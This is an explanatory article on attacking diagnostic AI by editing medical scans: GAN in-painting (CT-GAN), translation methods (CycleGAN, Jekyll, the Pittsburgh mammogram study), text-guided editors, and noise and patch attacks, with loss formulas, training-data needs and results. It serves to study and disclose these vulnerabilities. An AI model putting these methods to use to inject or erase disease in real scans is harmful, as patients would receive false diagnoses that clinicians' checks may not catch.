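# GAN-edited medical images as attacks on diagnostic AI

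## What does it mean to attack a diagnostic AI by editing the disease in a scan?

A hospital takes a mammogram (a breast X-ray) of a woman who does not have cancer. A computer program then alters the image so that it appears to contain a tumour but otherwise looks like the same breast. An AI model for diagnosing breast cancer reports cancer in the altered image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment on stored images from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Their model reported cancer in most of the cancer-free images that it had classified correctly before the change. They also erased cancers from the images of women who had them, and the model then missed nearly all the cancers it had found before.

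A diagnosis-relevant edit changes the part of a scan that determines the diagnosis and leaves the rest as it was. Adding a sign of disease to a healthy scan is called an injection, and erasing one from a diseased scan is called a removal. The target model is the diagnostic AI that the attacker wants to mislead. A generative adversarial network (GAN) made the edits in Pittsburgh. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing, with one making images and the other judging whether they are real.

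### From pixels to a diagnosis

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel as a grid of numbers and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each disease it covers. The Pittsburgh classifier received mammograms at 1728 by 1408 pixels, shrunk from originals of up to 4096 by 3328, and returned a probability of malignancy. Because lesions are small relative to the breast, Zhou and colleagues designed the network to compute features over regions about 400 pixels wide and keep only the strongest response for each feature. One convincing lesion anywhere in the image can therefore decide the score for the whole image.

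A threshold turns the score into a diagnosis. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a borderline mammogram's score from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the diagnosis to cancer, just as raising a clear case from 0.01 to 0.99 does. The 0.5 threshold is a convention, and developers can choose another. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used 0.5 for a classifier that covers a single lung condition, but tuned a separate threshold for each disease in a model that covers 15.

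At a given threshold, a classifier's sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it labels positive, and its specificity is the share of disease-free cases it labels negative. On unaltered test images, the Pittsburgh model labeled 44 of 74 cancer images positive, a sensitivity of 59.5%, and 319 of 364 cancer-free images negative, a specificity of 87.6%. So even without an attack, it missed 30 cancers and raised 45 false alarms. A lower threshold would probably have caught some of those 30 cancers but also raised more false alarms.

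The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two cancer images the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy images 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cancer image has the higher score in five of the six possible cancer-healthy pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the model finds one of the two cancers and clears two of the three healthy images. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 leaves the AUC unchanged, but the model now finds both cancers and clears only one healthy image.

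The Pittsburgh model had an AUC of 0.82. Zhou and colleagues had wanted at least 0.80, because it is hard to learn much from fooling a model that is often wrong.

Each of these measures compares the model's output with a label, but an edited scan has two labels. The image label describes what the scan now shows, and the patient label describes the patient's actual condition. If an attacker edits all five scans in the example above so that the healthy ones look diseased and the diseased ones look healthy, and the model scores them perfectly by what they now show, its AUC is 1.0 against the image labels and 0 against the patient labels. An AUC for edited scans therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which label the researchers used, which varies between studies.

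### How a GAN learns to make images

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The other, the discriminator, receives both real training images and generated ones, and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve until the fake money is indistinguishable from the real money.

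The standard training objective puts this contest into one line:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* is a real image, *z* is a set of random numbers, *G(z)* is the image the generator makes from them, *D* is the discriminator's probability that an image is real, and 𝔼 is an average over many images. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives fakes a probability near 0. Training the discriminator therefore raises the whole expression. The generator affects only the second term, and its training lowers that term by leading it to produce fakes that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

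Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the generator does best only when its images follow the same distribution as the real ones, at which point the discriminator returns 1/2 for every image. This guarantee does not extend to real networks, which are trained by alternating small updates to the generator and the discriminator. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so the second term gives the generator very little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed training the generator to maximise log *D(G(z))* instead, which has the same end point but provides a stronger signal at the start.

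A GAN in this original form generates an image of no particular patient. To edit an existing patient's scan, the generator has to start from that scan instead of random numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained one generator to turn cancer mammograms into images that the discriminator would accept as cancer-free, and a second to do the reverse. They penalized both generators for departing from the original image.

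### Noise, patches and edited disease

Edited scans are a type of adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues trace the formal study of such inputs to 2004 and to the tricks spammers used to get past e-mail filters. For medical images, three kinds matter here.

In a noise attack, the attacker makes small, usually invisible changes to many pixels, computed by an algorithm to make the model give a wrong output. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a harmless mole, which the classifier called benign with more than 99% confidence. With added noise too faint for a human to see, the classifier called the same mole malignant with 100% confidence. In a patch attack, the attacker places a visible, sticker-like pattern in the image for the same purpose.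 A diagnosis-relevant edit changes the sign of disease itself, so that the image fits the wrong diagnosis.

Attacking with noise or patches requires no knowledge of anatomy, and both methods have worked very well against medical models. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. Noise computed on the target model itself lowered the AUC to 0.000 on all three, meaning the model ranked practically every positive case below every negative one. Patches also lowered it to 0.000. Noise computed on a separately trained model of the same design still brought the AUC below 0.10.

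Whether an edited tumour is an adversarial example depends on the definition. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a paper on AI that reads heart tracings, defines adversarial attacks as small changes to an input that preserve its meaning but cause large errors. An injected tumour doesn't meet this definition because it changes the meaning of the image. Pal and colleagues object that anyone can change a classifier's output by changing how the disease looks, and that such a change exposes no weakness in the classifier. They want to see the prediction change while a clinician's reading stays the same.

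Their own attack mostly meets this standard. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and an algorithm adjusts the model's text prompt until the classifier fails. In the single-disease test, clinicians read 95.9% of the resulting images exactly as they had read the originals. Although a generative model produced these images, very few of them are diagnosis-relevant edits, and their effect is closer to that of noise attacks. In the 15-disease test the share was 73.8%, so about a quarter of the images did change in a way that mattered to a clinician.

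The objection is partly fair, since a classifier that reports a tumour in a picture of a tumour has read the picture correctly, and it would be odd to call it fragile. But the patient still receives the wrong diagnosis, and Zhou and colleagues consider this the harder case because a radiologist who checks the model's answer against the image finds that the two agree. The usual remedy, a more accurate classifier, may not help. If an edit were perfect, the image would hold no trace of the patient's true condition, and even the best possible reader, human or machine, would get it wrong every time. A model can do well against noise attacks, which test whether it relies on the right evidence in an image, and still do badly against edits, which make that evidence false.

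### From training data to attack

Medical researchers took up GANs mainly because they had too few images to train diagnostic software. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 publications that apply GANs and related training methods to cancer imaging, and groups them by the problems they address. Most of these problems are practical, such as scarce data, privacy and the cost of expert annotation.

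Two papers from mid-2018 already contain most of what an attacker would need. *CT-Realistic Lung Nodule Simulation from 3D Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a GAN that fills an erased sphere in a lung CT scan with a simulated nodule, to improve software that outlines diseased lungs. In *Conditional Infilling GANs for Data Augmentation in Mammogram Classification*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018) did what amounts to injection and removal, using a GAN to add malignant lesions to 8,648 small mammogram patches and remove them from 1,832 others. A classifier trained on these and real patches reached an AUC of 0.896, slightly above the 0.887 reached with conventional methods of enlarging the data.

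In November 2018, Becker, Jendele and colleagues presented the same kind of edit as a possible cyber-attack in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, though they did not think the threat was imminent. They pointed out that changing a single pixel can make a neural network misclassify an image but would not fool a human observer, whereas a GAN might mislead both people and software. Their images were small, and at the largest size, 512 by 408 pixels, grid-like flaws made many of the fakes recognizable.

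In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues moved from flat images to three-dimensional CT scans. They added and removed lung cancer automatically and worked out how an attacker might do this inside a hospital network. The Science article by Finlayson and colleagues followed in March 2019 and introduced a policy audience to adversarial examples in medicine, focusing mainly on insurance fraud. They wrote that nobody had yet found such an attack in actual health care. The Pittsburgh study of 2021 raised the resolution of edited mammograms to 1728 by 1408 pixels, still well below that of the originals.

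GANs are no longer the only tool for this. Text-guided editors are image models that change a picture according to a written instruction, and some are general commercial products not built for medicine. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten such editors, including Google's Nano-Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image, on real chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. They produced 30,000 healthy scans with a lesion added and 30,000 diseased scans with the lesion removed. Becker's group needed 680 mammograms and its own training run before it could edit anything, but an attacker with a ready-made editor can skip that step.

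The first attempt at such an edit may be poor. *MieDB-100k* (2026), which introduces a dataset for medical image editing, warns that general-purpose editors are prone to severe hallucinations on medical images, and trains specialised models instead. Chen and colleagues had an AI model write each instruction, Nano-Banana carry it out, and an AI model check the result and send back corrections. This continued until the edit passed or the case reached the limit on rounds and was discarded. Their 60,000 images are good evidence that the editors can make these edits with that much help, but weaker evidence of what a single typed request would produce.

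## How does a GAN change a finding and leave the rest of the scan alone?

A generator that starts from a patient's scan could still fool the discriminator by replacing a cancerous mammogram with another woman's healthy breast, so an edit needs a second constraint that ties the result to the original scan. One method, in-painting, blanks out a small region and uses a network to fill it to match its surroundings. The other, image-to-image translation, uses a network to convert the whole image from one kind to another, such as healthy to diseased, and penalises the network during training for losing the original.

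### Filling a gap in a CT scan

A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that record the density of the body at every point. A lung scan with 600 slices of 512 by 512 has about 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels. Mirsky and colleagues estimated that the most advanced GANs of the time could handle about 2 million pixels, too few to generate a whole scan, so their program, CT-GAN, works on a small piece. It cuts out a block of tissue around the place to edit and rescales it to a cube 32 voxels wide. It then blanks out a 16-voxel-wide cube in the middle, and a generator fills the blank. The program returns the block to its original scale, blends it with the original tissue and puts it back in the scan.

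The generator fills in a blank of 4,096 voxels inside a cube of 32,768. Ignoring the rescaling, the cube is 1/4,800 of the scan and the blank is 1/38,400. The network receives only the cube, so the rest of the scan stays exactly as the scanner recorded it.

During training, the program blanks out the centre of a cube of real tissue and the generator fills it in. The discriminator receives the blanked cube together with a complete one, and estimates whether the complete one is the original or the generator's version. Because the discriminator can compare the filling with its surroundings, a nodule that looks convincing by itself still fails if it doesn't join up with the tissue around it.

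This way of training needs matched pairs of images. Osuala and colleagues call translation paired when the training data contain both the input and the intended output for each sample. Medicine rarely offers such pairs, because a patient can't be scanned with and without a tumour at the same moment. In-painting avoids this problem by pairing each cube with its own blanked copy.

The generator fills the gap according to its training data. CT-GAN has two networks with the same architecture, one for injection and one for removal. The injection network was trained only on cubes centred on lung nodules (small round masses) between 10 and 16 mm across, a size at which cancer becomes a concern. It therefore draws a large nodule in the middle of any blank it receives, including a blank in healthy lung. The removal network was trained only on cubes with benign nodules less than 3 mm across. When the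 program blanks out a tumour, this network fills the space with similar tissue, containing at most a tiny benign nodule. Neither network needs disease labels or any representation of a diagnosis.

Mirsky and colleagues built a modest training set from 888 public CT scans on which radiologists had marked the position and size of nodules. For injection, they used the 169 nodules that measured 10 to 16 mm. For removal, they ran detection software on scans where the radiologists had marked no nodules, and randomly picked 867 of the tiny ones it found. They then flipped, shifted and rotated each sample to make 66 more versions of it, which brought the totals to 11,323 cubes for injection and 58,089 for removal. The injection network still learned from only 169 different tumours, so it could probably generate only a limited variety. Each network trained for 26 hours on one graphics card.

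The generator uses the real tissue around the blank, which makes up seven-eighths of the cube, to match new tissue to the nearby structures and image grain. Lung tumours usually attach to structures such as an airway or the lung wall, so a believable tumour has to connect to whatever this patient has there. The fine grain left by CT scanners varies from place to place in the image. Rescaling blurs the grain, so CT-GAN adds noise to disguise the blur before blending the block back in.

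Mirsky and colleagues tested what happens without this context. They used software to paste tumours cut from other patients' scans into ten healthy scans, then asked a radiologist to tell these from ten scans with real cancers. The radiologist recognised all ten pasted tumours but also called three of the real cancers fake. The pasted scans contained severed airways, patches of mismatched grain and borders that didn't line up. The test was small, but it is informative because the pasted tumours were real. Their shape and texture couldn't have been wrong, so the radiologist must have recognised them by their poor fit with the new surroundings.

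In-painting is also limited because a person or program must first choose the region to replace. To remove nodules, CT-GAN relies on other software to find them and repeats the process for each one. This suits a compact mass much better than a disease that spreads across an organ, where there may be no single region to blank out that would leave enough healthy tissue for context.

### Redrawing a whole mammogram

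A mammogram is flat and much smaller than a CT scan, so a network can process the whole image at once. Zhou and colleagues still had to shrink their images, because GAN training becomes unstable at high resolution. In-painting doesn't have this problem, because the cube stays the same size however large the scan is.

Both generators are separately trained U-Nets. A U-Net first condenses an image through a series of layers, which lets it combine information from distant parts of the picture, and then builds it back up to full size. Shortcuts between the two halves carry across fine detail that the condensing would otherwise remove. The network computes every pixel of the output mammogram afresh, including those that should stay the same.

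Take the removal generator. Let *y* be a real mammogram with cancer and *y*<sub>fn</sub> the cancer-free version that the generator makes from it. Training adjusts the generator to minimise this loss:

$$\text{Loss}_{\text{gen}} = -\,\mathrm{Dis}(y_{\text{fn}}) + \frac{\lVert y_{\text{fn}} - y \rVert_2^2}{\lVert y \rVert_2^2}$$

The first term, the realism term, is the negative of Dis. Dis is the natural logarithm of the discriminator's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an image is real. The term is about 0.1 when the estimate for the generator's output is 0.9, and 2.3 when the estimate is 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended this form for its stronger training signal.

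The change of diagnosis comes entirely from the images used to train the discriminator. For the generator that removes cancer, the discriminator's real examples are all mammograms without cancer, so an output must both look like a mammogram and lack the signs of cancer to pass as real. The generator that adds cancer has the same loss, but with the cancerous and cancer-free images swapped.

The second term, the relative squared difference, is the sum of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the output and the original, divided by the sum of the original's squared pixel values. An exact copy scores 0. The division puts bright and dark images on the same scale. Zhou and colleagues added this term because a lesion is small compared with the breast, so a faithful edit has to reproduce nearly all of the original image.

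Neither term contains the location of the lesion, so the second term limits how much the image changes but not where. Suppose every pixel in a mammogram has a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator that brightens 1% of the pixels by 0.2, roughly as if it were drawing a mass, produces a relative squared difference of 0.0016, the same as a generator that brightens the whole image by 0.02.

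The two terms together keep the edit near the lesion. A change to healthy tissue adds to the squared difference and normally doesn't make the image look free of cancer, so training discourages it. This confinement is indirect and depends on which features the discriminator has learned to associate with cancer. If the mammograms with cancer also tended to be denser or brighter than the others, the generator could lower its loss by altering density or brightness throughout the breast.

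The order of training also helps. Zhou and colleagues first trained the generator on the second term alone, until the relative squared difference fell below 0.002. The generator could therefore already copy scans well when adversarial training began, and only the realism term moved its output away from the original.

The discriminator has a loss of its own, in which *x* is a real mammogram without cancer:

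$$\text{Loss}_{\text{dis}} = -\,\mathrm{Dis}(x) + \mathrm{Dis}(y_{\text{fn}}) + \lvert \mathrm{Dis}(x) - 1 \rvert + \mathrm{GP}(x)$$

The first two terms are the discriminator's usual objective. Zhou and colleagues added the third term to keep training from diverging. Because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, this term equals 1 − Dis(*x*), so in effect it counts the real image a second time. Without it, the discriminator could lower all its scores together with almost no effect on its objective. GP is a gradient penalty, which grows when a slight change to an image causes a sharp change in its score. A smoother score gives the generator better guidance on how to adjust its output.

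The discriminator started this training as a copy of the target model with a new final layer. Zhou and colleagues did this to save time, but it affects how far their results apply to other attackers, because the generators learned what cancer looks like from features of the same model that the edited images were later meant to mislead. An attacker without a copy of the model would have to start from something else. Zhou and colleagues think such generators could possibly be trained on images from outside the hospital, but they didn't try it, and they tested the edits on only one diagnostic model.

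### Keeping the patient recognisable

Comparing the output with the original pixel by pixel is one answer to the lack of matched pairs. CycleGAN, a method for unpaired translation, offers another. It needs only two separate collections of images, such as mammograms of some women with cancer and of other women without it. It trains two generators together: *G* turns healthy images into diseased ones, and *F* turns diseased images into healthy ones. Each has its own discriminator. An extra penalty, called cycle consistency, links the two generators:

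$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1$$

*x* is a healthy image, *y* is a diseased one, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences. The first term measures how much a healthy image differs from the original after passing through both generators in turn. The second does the same for a diseased image, with the generators in the opposite order. If *G* produced an image of a different person, *F* could not recover the original, and the penalty would be large. The edited image therefore has to keep enough information about the patient for the other generator to undo the edit.

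Cycle consistency is a weaker constraint than the one used in Pittsburgh because it compares the original with the image reconstructed from the edit, not with the edited image. One generator can therefore darken the whole picture without penalty, as long as the other learns to lighten it again.

Becker and colleagues saw something like this when they trained CycleGAN on mammograms. Early in training, the network adjusted the contrast and brightness of the entire image. It then began adding or removing glandular tissue, which changed the density of the breast, and later learned to treat thickened skin as a sign of cancer. It began adding or removing individual masses only at the end. It tended to place new masses on top of something already present, such as an islet of breast tissue, and it sometimes turned a large benign calcification (a calcium deposit) into a mass. The researchers thought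 the lesions it added generally looked somewhat more realistic than the areas where it had removed one. These are impressions from watching the training, not measurements, but they fit the mathematics. The loss didn't include lesion locations, so the network learned whatever separated the two collections, including features other than the tumour.

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, checkerboard patterns became prominent after about 160,000 training steps, so the team went back to an earlier version of the network. They attribute the patterns to the way GANs enlarge an image from a condensed version, and suspect their small dataset made the problem worse. Mirsky and colleagues also tried CycleGAN before settling on in-painting, but found that it couldn't inject realistic cancer into three-dimensional tissue. They too thought a shortage of training samples might be the cause, along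 with the complexity of the anatomy.

A more direct remedy is to include the lesion's location in the loss. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *An Adversarial Learning Approach to Medical Image Synthesis for Lesion Detection*, did this for a peaceful purpose, producing healthy-looking versions of brain and liver scans to help software outline tumours. Their training data included a mask *M* for each diseased image, with the value 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere. To the usual CycleGAN terms they added this penalty:

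$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\lVert (1 - M) \odot (F(y) - y) \rVert_2^2$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Multiplying by 1 − *M* sets all differences inside the lesion to zero, so the penalty counts only changes outside it. After training, the network can find the lesion without a mask. The penalty applies only to removing lesions, since a healthy image has no lesion to outline.

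Sun and colleagues also added a shortcut from the removal network's input to its output, so that the network had to learn only the difference between the two images. The shortcut improved the results more than the mask did. Plain CycleGAN scored 21.3 decibels on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely one image matches another. The shortcut raised this to 27.3, which corresponds to about a quarter of the squared error, and the mask penalty raised it further to 28.4. The shortcut makes copying easy and requires no outlines from experts.

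Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) took a different approach to the same goal in *Jekyll*, an attack that adds disease to chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Jekyll treats the patient's identity as something a computer can measure, which is reasonable because the pattern of blood vessels in a retina or the shape of a ribcage can reveal whose image it is. A doctor or a program might notice if a new image didn't match the patient's earlier ones.

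Jekyll starts from CycleGAN and adds two terms to its loss:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{cycle}}L_{\text{cycle}} + \lambda_{\text{disease}}L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda_{\text{identity}}L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first term is the contest with the discriminators, the second is cycle consistency, and each λ sets how much its term counts. The disease term comes from a separate classifier already trained to recognise the disease, and it is large when that classifier finds little sign of disease in the edited image. Mangaokar and colleagues found they needed this term because the signs can be subtle, such as a slightly wider heart, and without it the generator tended to output a near copy of its input.

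The identity term uses a network that has learned to tell patients apart by their images. An attacker has only one image of the victim, which is too little to teach a network to recognise that person. Jekyll therefore ignores the network's final answer and takes the features from one of its inner layers, which describe what makes any patient's image distinctive. With φ standing for these features, the term is:

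$$L_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(G(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert \varphi(F(G(x))) - \varphi(G(x)) \rVert_1\big]$$

The first part compares the original image with the edited one, which cycle consistency does not do. The second part compares the edited image with the result of the round trip. Neither part penalizes changes that don't affect the features the network uses to tell people apart.

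Mangaokar and colleagues then removed terms to see what each contributed. They also tried Pix2Pix, the paired method that CT-GAN builds on. They had no true pairs, so they matched each healthy image with a random diseased one. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of edited images that a disease classifier labelled diseased, and the second is the percentage that an identity classifier assigned to the right patient. These classifiers were separate from the ones used to train Jekyll and were trained on different patients.

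| Version | Enlarged heart | Fluid around the lungs | Advanced diabetic eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jekyll with all terms | 82.8 / 95.2 | 95.7 / 94.4 | 100 / 88.4 |
| Without the disease term | 49.4 / 94.6 | 55.2 / 97.1 | 89.3 / 93.8 |
| Without the identity term | 75.7 / 86.7 | 97.5 / 91.4 | 99.8 / 82.2 |
| Without either (plain CycleGAN) | 45.2 / 94.2 | 44.2 / 96.9 | 96.7 / 85.0 |
| Pix2Pix on random pairs | 62.2 / 0.3 | 97.6 / 0.08 | 100 / 0.1 |

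The Pix2Pix row gives the results when nothing ties the output to the patient. The network drew the disease well enough, but at best three edited images in a thousand still matched the right person. On chest X-rays, plain CycleGAN kept the patient recognisable in about 95% of cases but added the disease in fewer than half, presumably because the easiest edit to reverse is one that changes very little. The disease term accounts for most of the improvement on the X-rays. The identity term had a smaller effect, raising the share of correctly matched patients by 3 to 9 percentage points. Mangaokar and colleagues noticed that images made without it were also blurrier and noisier.

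Keeping a patient recognisable is a looser standard than leaving the rest of the scan alone, because an identity classifier can match an X-ray to the right person even if many of its details have changed. For example, Jekyll's X-rays are only 256 by 256 pixels, and it slightly blurred the watermarks printed on the originals, so the researchers sharpened the watermarks before showing the images to doctors. In-painting would have left a watermark in the corner untouched.

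Disease can also alter the features that identify a patient. Fluid around the lungs hides some of these features, and the pale spots of advanced diabetic eye disease disrupt the pattern of blood vessels. A realistic edit of such a finding therefore has to change some of what makes the scan recognisable as that patient's. Mangaokar and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the edited images that no longer matched their patients.

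These are also the diseases where whole-image translation has the clearest advantage, because it doesn't need a region to cut out. Mangaokar and colleagues claim further advantages over CT-GAN, but some of these rest on a misreading. They say CT-GAN edits one flat slice from the middle of a scan and needs manual touch-ups, whereas Mirsky and colleagues say it fills three-dimensional cubes and runs without human help. Jekyll does make its edit in a single pass through one network, while CT-GAN takes more than a dozen steps.

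### From trained networks to written instructions

All the methods so far require an attacker to collect medical images and train a network for one kind of edit. Diffusion models, which power most text-guided editors, arrive already trained. They also learn without a discriminator. In the standard form, training takes an image *x*<sub>0</sub>, mixes it with a known amount of random noise ε, and has a network estimate the noise:

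$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2$$

The number ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step *t* increases, so *x*<sub>t</sub> ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The network's estimate of the noise is ε<sub>θ</sub>, and *c* is text that describes the image. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network estimates. The text guides each step because the network has learned which images go with which words. Diffusion models are easier to train on very large and varied collections than GANs because their training target is fixed, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that keeps changing.

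Given a mask, such a model can edit an existing scan by in-painting. The program keeps the area outside the mask matched to the original at every step, and the model generates only what lies inside. This resembles CT-GAN, except that a written description determines what fills the gap, instead of a training set with only one kind of nodule. One network can therefore add a lesion, remove it or draw a different one. However, many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, and compressing and restoring it can slightly alter pixels outside the mask unless the program pastes the originals back.

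Without a mask, the model takes the original picture and an instruction, such as a request to remove a lesion, and produces a complete new picture. Such editors typically learn from examples that consist of a picture, an instruction and the desired result. From these, the model learns where an instruction applies and how much of the picture to keep. The edit is confined to the finding only because edits in the training examples usually were. Zhou and colleagues included a loss term that measured how far the output departed from the same patient's mammogram, but someone who types a request into an already trained editor has no such control.

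Chen and colleagues made their collection of edited scans using both editors that need a mask and editors that follow instructions. For the masks, they reused the regions that Nano-Banana, an instruction-based editor, had already changed, so nobody had to outline lesions by hand. They found those regions by subtracting the original image from the edited one and keeping only the areas with large differences. They probably had to ignore small differences because Nano-Banana also slightly changed pixels outside the intended edit.

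Researchers already use these editors routinely on scans. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes an experiment with Nano-Banana on 200 chest X-rays, half showing pneumonia and half normal. In one test, the editor removed printed labels and side markers while preserving the anatomy. In another, it added a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar from an old infection, to the normal X-rays only. The tests checked whether pneumonia classifiers react to features unrelated to pneumonia. The second test made the same kind of edit as an injection attack, though without the intent to deceive, using a general-purpose product.

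Attackers therefore need less data than before. Training Jekyll to add an enlarged heart took about 17 hours and some 36,700 chest X-rays labeled with diseases and anonymous patient numbers. CT-GAN needed far fewer examples, but radiologists had to have marked where the nodules were. The company that built a ready-made editor has already gathered the training data, most of which was presumably not medical.

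Using an image editor instead of training a GAN changes the skill required more than it removes the need for skill. Training a GAN takes experience with machine learning, including knowing to stop before checkerboard patterns appear. Using an editor takes enough medical knowledge to describe a plausible finding and notice when the result is wrong, though Chen and colleagues had AI models do much of that work too. An existing editor can also be adapted to produce better medical results. *Med-Banana* (2025) adapts two, Qwen-Image-Edit and FireRed-Image-Edit, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Its training material includes records of both failed and successful medical edits. Adapting an editor also takes data and some expertise, but much less than building an image model from scratch.

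Three-dimensional scans remain harder for these tools. Chen and colleagues edited only two-dimensional images, and they list CT as a type of scan still to be covered. A tumour in a CT scan spans several neighbouring slices, and its shape and position must stay consistent from one to the next. An editor that handles one image at a time has no built-in way to ensure this, whereas CT-GAN generates the nodule's full depth at once.

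## How does an edited lesion differ from a patch or added noise?

An attacker who wants a model to report cancer in a healthy scan can add faint noise, place a patch or paint in a tumour. Noise and patches exploit flaws in how a model processes images, whereas an edited lesion works best on a model that interprets images accurately. Researchers don't always distinguish between these methods. For example, *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches, describes CT-GAN's tumours as adversarial noise.

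### What limits the change

To compute noise, an attacker uses the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would make the model's answer worse. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label and *J* is the model's loss, which is large when the output is far from *y*. The attack raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss, and a small ε keeps the change invisible. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

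*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) repeats the usual explanation of why such small steps work. For small changes, a model's score is almost a weighted sum of the pixels, so many tiny effects can add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.05. If every pixel moves by ε in the right direction, the score shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out and the typical shift is 0.05, a hundred times smaller. The attacker therefore has to know or guess which directions the model is sensitive to.

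A patch attack limits the area of the change instead of its strength. The pixels inside the patch can take any value, and attackers typically compute them by projected gradient descent too, according to *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*. The patch can be a physical sticker on a traffic sign. On a scan, it can resemble an obstruction or a scanner defect, according to *Filtered-ViT*.

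An edited lesion has no fixed limit on strength or area. An edited tumour can be as large and bright as a real one, provided it looks like disease and fits the patient's anatomy. Researchers can't define this condition with the distance measures they use to keep noise small.

A painted-in lesion and faint noise can produce the same relative squared change, a measure included in the Pittsburgh generators' loss. This measure is the sum of the squared pixel changes divided by the sum of the original squared pixel values. In an image of 10,000 pixels, each with the value 1, a lesion that raises 100 pixels by 0.5 gives (100 × 0.5²) / 10,000 = 0.0025. Noise that changes every pixel by 0.05 gives (10,000 × 0.05²) / 10,000, which is also 0.0025.

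Other common measures do separate the two, but which change is bigger depends on the measure. The largest change to any single pixel is ten times greater for the tumour, but the noise changes a hundred times as many pixels. A bright 100-pixel sticker in the corner of the image would match the tumour on all three measures, because none of them depends on where the changed pixels are or what they depict.

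The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. Random noise that changed the original photograph by the same distance was imperceptible. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but usually a large one by these measures, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A better formula is unlikely to solve the problem, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the classification task.

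### Noise and patches against medical models

Very faint noise can defeat ordinary medical classifiers. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise malignancy in chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. They then applied projected gradient descent with an ε of 0.004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI.

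In each case, the accuracies before and after adding the noise sum to about 100%. This suggests that the noise reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. If it had reversed only the correct answers, accuracy would have fallen close to zero. The 25.6% accuracy that remained on CT is therefore probably not a sign of partial resistance to the noise.

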